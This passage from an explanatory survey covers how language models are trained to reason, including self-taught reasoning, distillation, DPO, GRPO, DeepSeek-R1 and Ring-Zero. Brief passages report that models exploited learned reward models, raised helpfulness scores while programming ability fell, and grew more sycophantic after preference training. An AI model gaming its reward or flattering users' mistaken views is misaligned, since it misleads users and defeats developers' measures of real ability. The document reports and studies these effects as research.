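3. For each problem the model got wrong, the prompt now includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes an explanation that leads to it. If the explanation does reach that answer, it joins the training set with the hint removed, as if the model had found it unaided.
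4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on both groups of explanations. They use the ordinary objective, with *Generative Reward Models* (2024) spelling out that the explanation and the answer together form the text to copy.
5. The newly trained model attempts all the problems again, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

The hint matters because without it the model never trains on the problems it fails, and the cycle stalls once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer choices:

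| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone (73.0%). The GSM8K scores are very low by current standards. Hints hardly helped there because they added explanations for only 0.5% of the training problems. They helped most with adding long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%.

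STaR's filter checks only the final answer. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the poor reasoning behind it enters the training set. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more random to collect more solutions, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model must also be able to solve some problems already, and the older GPT-2 could not learn this way even on arithmetic. Keeping right answers and dropping wrong ones is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 or 0, so STaR is closely related to reinforcement learning, though training a model on its own correct solutions usually stops improving it sooner than reinforcement learning does.

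### Examples from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from solutions written by a teacher model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach popular. After a round of RL, DeepSeek had the model write solutions, kept the good ones and added examples from other tasks. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from the published record, puts the totals at about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on all 800,000 or so examples. Creating this data took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used to train R1 and its predecessor, and DeepSeek put the cost of those 5,000 hours at $10,000. DeepSeek also tried large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model and concluded that small models trained this way may not match distilled ones.

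Other groups then looked for the smallest training set that would work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could answer. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions, across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

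Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned a model on only 817 examples. They started from tens of millions of problems, kept those that even strong reasoning models often got wrong, and chose solutions that explained the difficult steps and included checks of the results. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a large training set and ended with 1.2 million examples. These cover only about 75,000 questions, because the teacher model answered each one 16 times.

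| Training set | Examples | Teacher | Base model | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.3 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | several models and people | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0 |

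The s1 model reached 56.7% with a technique applied when the model was run. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" instead, which often led the model to recheck its work.

Distillation has also become the subject of a trade dispute. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026).

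### How many examples are needed?

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that 1,000 examples work so well because pretraining has already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning only activates an ability the model already has. Ye and colleagues hold the same view, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and treats this as something the s1 result revealed.

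The best evidence for this view is that the same 817 examples could not make up for an older model's weaker pretraining. Ye and colleagues used them to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size as the Qwen2.5 model but was pretrained on less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the Qwen2.5 model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

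Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, report two findings that suggest models don't absorb much new knowledge during fine-tuning. First, fine-tuning worked about as well when they changed fewer than 5% of the parameters, using a method called LoRA. Second, they gave the original models several attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. On a set of olympiad problems, one attempt by a fine-tuned model succeeded about as often as 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the training.

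But larger sets do keep helping. The OpenThoughts team kept its recipe fixed while increasing the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, and scores rose. Li and colleagues used 16,000 traces to raise a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 54.2% to 69.4%, and it kept improving with up to 64,000. A similar model trained on the large DeepSeek set also scored well above s1 and LIMO, though with a different teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match that result.

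Much of the disagreement comes from differences between base models. Bespoke-Stratos-17K, a set of 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, appears in several of these papers. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 in one study and 63.3% in another. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% Guha and colleagues report for that model without the training. The smaller model scored 29.3% after training on a later set of 114,000 examples, and 69.0% after training on 1.2 million better-chosen ones. The small sets worked on a large, well-prepared model, while Guha and colleagues used a small one that had more to learn.

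The choice of benchmark also partly explains why small training sets appear to do so well. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5%, 16.7% and 26.7% on AIME 2024 in three different papers, a spread of only three questions. Muennighoff and colleagues compared training on their 1,000 examples with training on the full 59,000 and got 50.0% and 53.3%, a difference of one question. They concluded that the extra data brought no substantial gain. However, their 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a 13-point loss to a 20-point gain, so the test could easily have missed a large benefit. Both models scored about 93% on MATH-500, which left little room for improvement. The small sets also include questions from past AIME papers, so the test particularly favors them.

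LIMO's comparison with larger training sets is weaker than it looks. The paper's abstract reports a rise on AIME from 6.5% to 57.1%, but the 6.5% is the score of a model that had become worse after training on 100,000 short solutions. Ye and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples and measured 80.6% on MATH-500, while Guha and colleagues report 84.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples. A larger model from the same family should not do worse, so the comparison model was probably trained or scored incorrectly.

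The results suggest that about a thousand well-chosen examples can get a strong 32-billion-parameter model to write long solutions and check them, and that many more examples help further, especially with smaller models. Even a small set can take a lot of work to build, since strong models had to attempt a vast pool of problems before the researchers could pick out 817.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Ye and colleagues compared sets of 500 problems with solutions from the same teacher, and training on past AIME questions led to a score 16 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on easy questions. Guha and colleagues found that one or two good sources of questions worked better than 16 mixed together, and that filtering for difficult questions, or for questions that drew long answers, raised average scores in code and mathematics by 4 to 6 points. Without such filtering,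 more data can lower mathematics scores, as Akter and colleagues found.

### What a model learns from a trace

Checking the answers in the training examples made surprisingly little difference. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing wrong answers, and none clearly beat keeping every example. In the s1 set, a grading model marked only 53.6% of the solutions as correct. If the student improves even when about half its examples are wrong, it must be learning something other than the answers.

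Li and colleagues looked for it by damaging the examples in controlled ways. They took 4,618 correct traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, altered them, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For changes to the order of reasoning, another model first split each trace into steps wherever it checked itself, backtracked or changed direction. These are average scores over four mathematics benchmarks:

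| Training traces | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
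| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2.)

The researchers conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. The results from deleting and swapping steps support the claim about structure. A model trained on traces with two thirds of their steps missing gave answers nine times as long as the original model's and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, yet its average score was 53.5%, slightly below the original model's. The model trained on shuffled steps often opened with "Alternatively" before it had suggested a first approach. It had learned the phrases of careful reasoning without the connections between steps that make them useful.

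The second half of the conclusion is too strong. Suppose each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The original digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus 7% where the random digit happens to match), and each of the other nine appears only 7% of the time. The right digit remains the most likely one, so a model that favours its most likely token can still learn to write it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the examples teach the model to write random digits, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%. The numbers matter, but training can average out many errors in them. Small amounts of damage to the structure also had a mild effect. Disturbing a third of the steps lowered scores by 3 to 4 points, about as much as wrong answers did.

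The student therefore mainly learned how to organise a long attempt: when to check a result, when to give up on an approach, and how to carry on from there. Gandhi and colleagues found much the same in their number puzzle, where training on solutions with wrong answers prepared a Llama model for RL as well as training on correct ones did. Fine-tuning on ordinary short solutions, which don't show these behaviours, lowered the Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%.

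This applies to a model that could already do the mathematics. In the STaR experiments on addition, GPT-J initially couldn't add two-digit numbers, and training on sums with faulty working made its written steps nonsensical. The training objective explains the difference, because a model that already gives the right number a high probability needs little from the examples except the order of the steps. If the model doesn't know the number, it has only the example to learn from.

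### Errors that compound and unsuitable teachers

Fine-tuning trains a model to continue text written by the teacher, but in use the model must continue text it wrote itself. Once it writes something the teacher would not have written, it is continuing text unlike any of its training examples, so its next tokens are more likely to be wrong too. If each step has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would not have written, the model has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without one, but only a 37% chance of completing 100.

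In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a learner departs from the path with a small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers. A departure at step t spoils the T − t steps that follow, so the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

ε × (T − 1) + ε × (T − 2) + … + ε × 1 ≈ εT²/2

Doubling the length of the task quadruples the damage, so long reasoning traces make the problem worse. They also offer some protection, because they contain mistakes followed by corrections and so teach the student how to recover. However, the traces contain only the teacher's mistakes, and the student makes others. Both the s1 and LIMO models, for example, sometimes fell into endless repetition near the end of a long answer. Good examples never include such repetition, so they never show how to get out of it.

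The other common cause of failure is a teacher whose solutions are too unlike anything the student would write. Guha and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher in most of their experiments, as was standard for such datasets. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on graduate-level science questions and by 23 on an engineering entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ-32B's solutions averaged higher than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, by 1.9 points with code solutions and 2.6 points with mathematics. The student of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 0.5% on code benchmarks, far below the students of the other two.

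QwQ comes from the same family as the student, so its text was probably easier for the student to imitate. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from other differences, such as the length and layout of the traces, and the Phi result looks more like a failure to produce usable code at all. Still, Li and colleagues suggest that similarity to the student could be one possible reason the same traces helped some models much more than others in their work. Changing the teacher can help even when the questions stay the same. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the s1 team later replaced its Gemini traces with ones from DeepSeek-R1 and reported that the new model was better.

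The training objective suggests why imitating a teacher can harm a student model. If the student gives a teacher's token a probability of 0.001, the penalty is 6.9, more than 60 times the penalty for a token with a probability of 0.9. A trace full of unfamiliar phrasing contains many such low-probability tokens, and much of the training then goes into copying the teacher's style. This can be worse than no training at all. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, found that further imitation of a larger model's traces harmed Olmo 3.

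### On-policy distillation

One remedy for both failures is to let the student write and have the teacher mark each token. This is on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the training text comes from the model under training. Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In its usual form it repeats four steps:

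1. The student writes its own attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. It writes nothing itself.
3. A program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position and computes a penalty for the difference.
4. Training adjusts the student to lower the penalty, and the student writes new attempts.

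A common choice of penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

penalty at one position = Σᵥ p_S(v) × ln[p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

Here v runs over the vocabulary, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for v. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. In the egg problem, suppose that after "24 − 5 =" the student gives "18" a probability of 0.6 and "19" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The penalty is 0.6 × ln 60 + 0.4 × ln 0.404, or about 2.1. After "4 × 6 =", where both give "24" a probability close to 1, the penalty is close to zero. The penalty therefore corrects the student at the token where it goes wrong, whereas a reward for the final answer would show only that the whole attempt had failed.

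If the student does write "18", the teacher still scores the tokens that follow and may favour one that begins a correction, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes. Because the student writes every attempt itself, less of the training goes into phrasing it would never use.

The technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025) directly compares RL with on-policy distillation. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written traces and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the computing. Those hours exclude training the teacher, which had itself gone through RL, so only developers who already have a suitable teacher get this saving.

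The method also has stricter requirements for the teacher than ordinary distillation does. The developer needs the teacher's token probabilities, and in the basic version both models must divide text into the same tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely release full probabilities, so outsiders can usually only train their own models to imitate the text those models produce.

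## How does reward improve reasoning?

Training on reward needs only a judgement of each finished answer, whereas on-policy distillation needs a suitable teacher that can score every token. Developers can therefore train on reward even when no stronger model exists. The judgement may be a comparison between two answers or a score from a program that checks the result.

### Learning from preferences

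People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. To turn such choices into scores, developers train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a question and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

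Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training lowers the penalty −ln σ(r(better) − r(worse)) over many recorded choices, which raises the scores of better answers relative to worse ones.

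The RL that follows uses these scores as the reward. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again. Here it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers.

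This procedure is expensive and often unstable, since it involves several large models and constant generation of new text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the model that maximises the quantity above gives an answer y the probability

p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where p_ref is the starting model's probability and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives r(y) = β ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)] + β ln Z, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same question, so Z cancels. With y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the penalty becomes

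L_DPO = −ln σ(β ln[p(y₊)/p_ref(y₊)] − β ln[p(y₋)/p_ref(y₋)])

Lowering the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the starting model. The loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. They tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, but not on reasoning, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

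When used for reasoning, the formula has a weakness, because it depends only on how much the ratio between the two answers' probabilities changes. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correct solution and halves that of a wrong one, so the ratio grows by a factor of four. If the correct solution instead falls to half its original probability and the wrong one to an eighth, the ratio grows by the same factor and the penalty is the same, even though the model has become less likely to write the correct solution.

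Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran into this problem when they applied DPO to grade-school mathematics. They used Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, and the training problems of GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions per problem, a program compared the final answers with the known ones, and the researchers paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, 10 pairs per problem. If a problem had no correct solution, they used the human-written one. They then trained on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs and started the next round with the new model. To the DPO penalty they added an imitation term:

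L = L_DPO − α × ln p(y₊) / (length of y₊)

The added term is the ordinary fine-tuning penalty on the correct solution. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms and not only in comparison with the rejected text. The scores on GSM8K were:

| Training | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
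| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 |
| DPO with the imitation term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 |

The probabilities tracked during training help explain these results. Fine-tuning alone made both correct and wrong solutions more likely, presumably because they share most of their wording. DPO alone made correct solutions less likely. Only combining the two made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Fine-tuning first and then applying plain DPO did not help (60.3%), so the model needed the imitation term throughout.

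Training on new attempts from the improved model raised the score more than training on extra pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round brought the score to 74.8%, while a second round brought it to 78.0%. Every round used the same problems, and the gains shrank to half a point by the fourth. Part of the total gain was possible without training. When Pang and colleagues had the original model write 32 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, it scored 70.7%, so it could already solve many of the problems that it got wrong on a single attempt. With the same voting, the final model scored 88.7%.

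Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's preference pairs without such a check of the answers. They relied on delta learning, the idea that the quality of the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. They paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumed the larger model's answer was better. This avoids having to judge the answers, but they differ in more than the soundness of their reasoning, and the model being trained can learn those other differences too.

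One such side effect, sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's mistaken view), appeared in the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning. This version was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks them down into 125,000 pairs based on model size, 125,000 judged by a GPT model and 10,000 longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during this preference training and stayed high after RL. Training only on the pairs based on model size led to a higher rate than training only on the judged pairs.

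### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Developers don't need preference data or a reward model when they use a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer should be reinforced strongly if the model nearly always fails the problem, but not at all if the model always solves it. The training algorithm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model would have earned anyway.

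The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the language model, that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. This is costly. It is also difficult, especially with long reasoning, because the model may later revise whatever it has written so far. Shao and colleagues introduced a simpler method with DeepSeekMath in 2024, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses the model's other attempts at the same problem as the baseline:

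1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem. DeepSeekMath used 64 per problem, and later projects often use 16.
2. A program or a reward model scores each attempt.
3. For each attempt, the algorithm computes the advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to its size.
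5. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token, and a KL penalty may hold the model near a reference copy.
6. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two pushes up and six pushes down add up to zero. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

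| Correct attempts | Average reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare outcome gets a large advantage, positive for a success and negative for a failure. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens often with hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92% of the time, and a group of 16 contains none 85% of the time. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO and rewards only correctness, on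 the view that rewards for format can hinder exploration.

The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a model answers the egg problem with "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 18", training penalises the correct multiplication along with the wrong subtraction. This partly evens out over many attempts, because a correct first step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Scoring each step separately would avoid the problem, but it requires a way to judge the steps.

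The clipping rule compares a token's new probability with the one it had when the model wrote the attempt. With a limit of 20%, an update stops pushing a token up once its probability has gone from 0.10 to 0.12. A token that starts at 0.90 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping therefore restricts rare tokens most, and a rare token may begin an approach that the model seldom tries. DAPO raises the upper limit (to 28% in the experiments in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026)) and drops the KL penalty. Dropping the penalty makes some sense with verifiable rewards, because a program that compares answers doesn't become less accurate as the model changes.

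Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model using about 144,000 questions, and it reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. They still used a reward model to score the attempts. Separately, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions only, generated either by the starting model or by the current model as training progressed. Both methods did equally well at first, but using the current model's solutions worked clearly better later, once the model had changed enough for the starting model's solutions to be out of date. Pang and colleagues similarly found that a new round helped more than extra pairs.

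GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it needs fewer resources. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO on MATH with a common default setting, but nearly matched GRPO once the researchers tuned that setting.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek published a test of how far this method could go without any fine-tuning on example solutions. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format, and did not measure the quality of the reasoning. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale RL.

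In each of 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. On MATH, most of the improvement came from hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

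The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Longer attempts leave room to check a result and try another approach, so they were right more often, and the reward reinforced them.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. The word was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. But at step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in both score and length to that change. Some of the increase in "wait" may also be due to the higher limit.

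The base model had also seen examples of reasoning during pretraining. DeepSeek notes that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero showed that RL can produce a strong reasoning model without a fine-tuning stage, it did not show that a model can learn to reason from reward alone.

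R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek-R1 was the attempt to fix this, with four stages of training:

1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.** The researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
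2. **RL on reasoning problems.** The rewards were the same as for R1-Zero, with an additional one for keeping to a single language.
3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** This is the set that DeepSeek also used for distillation, and the stage 2 model wrote most of its solutions.
4. **RL on all kinds of tasks.** Reasoning problems kept their rule-based rewards, while reward models scored other answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

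*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, describes stage 3 as further training of the stage 2 model. DeepSeek's own account is that it fine-tuned the original base model again, so what the RL had taught passed on only through the solutions. The scores at each stage, in per cent, show what the extra work achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
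|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

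The final model, R1, is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and writing answers that a judge prefers, and clearly better at programming. The stages after R1-Zero brought little improvement in mathematics and science. R1 scores two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad and four lower on GPQA.

Most of the benefit from the reward models came quickly, and the researchers used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4. With longer training, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model was learning to raise its reward score at the expense of real ability, which is the kind of reward hacking that a KL penalty is meant to limit.

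### Ring-Zero at a trillion parameters

Most later experiments with RL straight from a base model used much smaller models. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token. The team, from Renmin University of China and the Chinese company Ant Group, used no human-written solutions after pretraining, although people still had to supply the problems and reference answers. The reward was again one point for a correct answer and one for the right format.

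The researchers tracked both pass@1 and pass@1024 to find out whether RL was adding abilities or only making existing ones more reliable. Both rose early in training, then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the early period discovery, in which RL brings out solutions the model had almost never produced, and the later period sharpening, in which RL makes known solutions more reliable.

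The pattern is plausible, but the researchers go too far in saying that it settles the question. The early rise could partly come from the base model learning to format its answers so that the checker accepts them. Lucky guesses also inflate pass@1024 on some tests. On AIME, for example, blind guessing would succeed within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. If scores level off near the top of such a measure, that doesn't prove that the model has stopped finding new methods.

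Plain RL produced text that was hard to read and much too long. In an early test on a related 104-billion-parameter model, the format rule didn't require the model to stop after its answer, and it added endless garbled text. The researchers then gave the format point only to answers that stopped after the closing tag, which fixed the problem. The length of the reasoning was harder to control. Even on easy problems it always solved, the model's answers kept getting longer. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but hardly increased the reward.

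Tang and colleagues trace this growth to how the algorithm adds up the tokens. In the first stage, every token counted equally, so a correct attempt of 8,000 tokens had four times the weight of one with 2,000. That explanation is incomplete, because long wrong attempts also gain weight. But the effect was clear when they compared the two rules: answers grew longer when every token counted equally and stayed the same length when every attempt did. The researchers wanted the growth at first, since a base model's answers are too short for hard problems, and then had to rein it in. They did this in three further stages:

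- **Self-distillation.** The model wrote several solutions to each problem. The researchers kept the shortest correct one, had the model cut any parts it identified as redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results.
- **A second round of RL.** Every attempt now had equal weight whatever its length, and the KL penalty was gone.
- **A third round of RL.** The researchers sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own length limit and its own instruction, so that users can choose how long the model reasons.

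| Stage | AIME 2026 (%) | Harvard–MIT tournament, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First RL | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| Self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| Second RL | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| Third RL, short reasoning | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Third RL, medium | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| Third RL, long | 91.4 | 78.4 |

The long setting scored half a point higher on AIME than the medium one but used more than twice as much text, about 20,800 tokens per answer compared with about 8,100. The results are somewhat lower than GPT-5.5's in the same comparison, which were 98.3% on AIME 2026 and 96.7% on the Harvard–MIT tournament, though Tang and colleagues call their results competitive with the leading models.

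The trillion-parameter model organised its reasoning under numbered headings without a special reward for doing so, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model had needed one. The researchers take this as a sign that scale makes hand-designed training rules unnecessary, although their own four stages contain many such rules. A judge model preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning to that of four other models on 90 AIME problems, and on the problems that all five solved, Ring-Zero used less than half as many tokens as the others. The paper concludes that people find this reasoning easier to follow, although the comparison relied on a language model's judgments rather than people's.

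Distillation can improve a small model's reasoning more than RL does. After 5,200 steps of RL, the smaller model scored 71.7% on AIME 2024, while the larger one scored 89.1% after 3,600. The smaller model scored 86.2% when it was instead fine-tuned on the larger one's solutions. DeepSeek had reached a similar conclusion about small models a year earlier.

During training, one program writes the attempts quickly and another computes the updates. They round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. On the 104-billion-parameter model, these differences built up until training collapsed within about 800 steps. The researchers fixed this by including the mismatch in the ratio that weights each update. Training also collapsed without the KL penalty in the first stage, though DAPO and Ring-Zero's second stage trained without one. The penalty seems to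 matter most when a base model is changing quickly.

### What this kind of reward requires

The method works only on problems whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek's RL data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The programming problems needed preparation because the competition websites don't publish their tests. The researchers had a model write candidate tests, discarded any that known correct programs failed and, of the rest, kept those that caught known incorrect programs.

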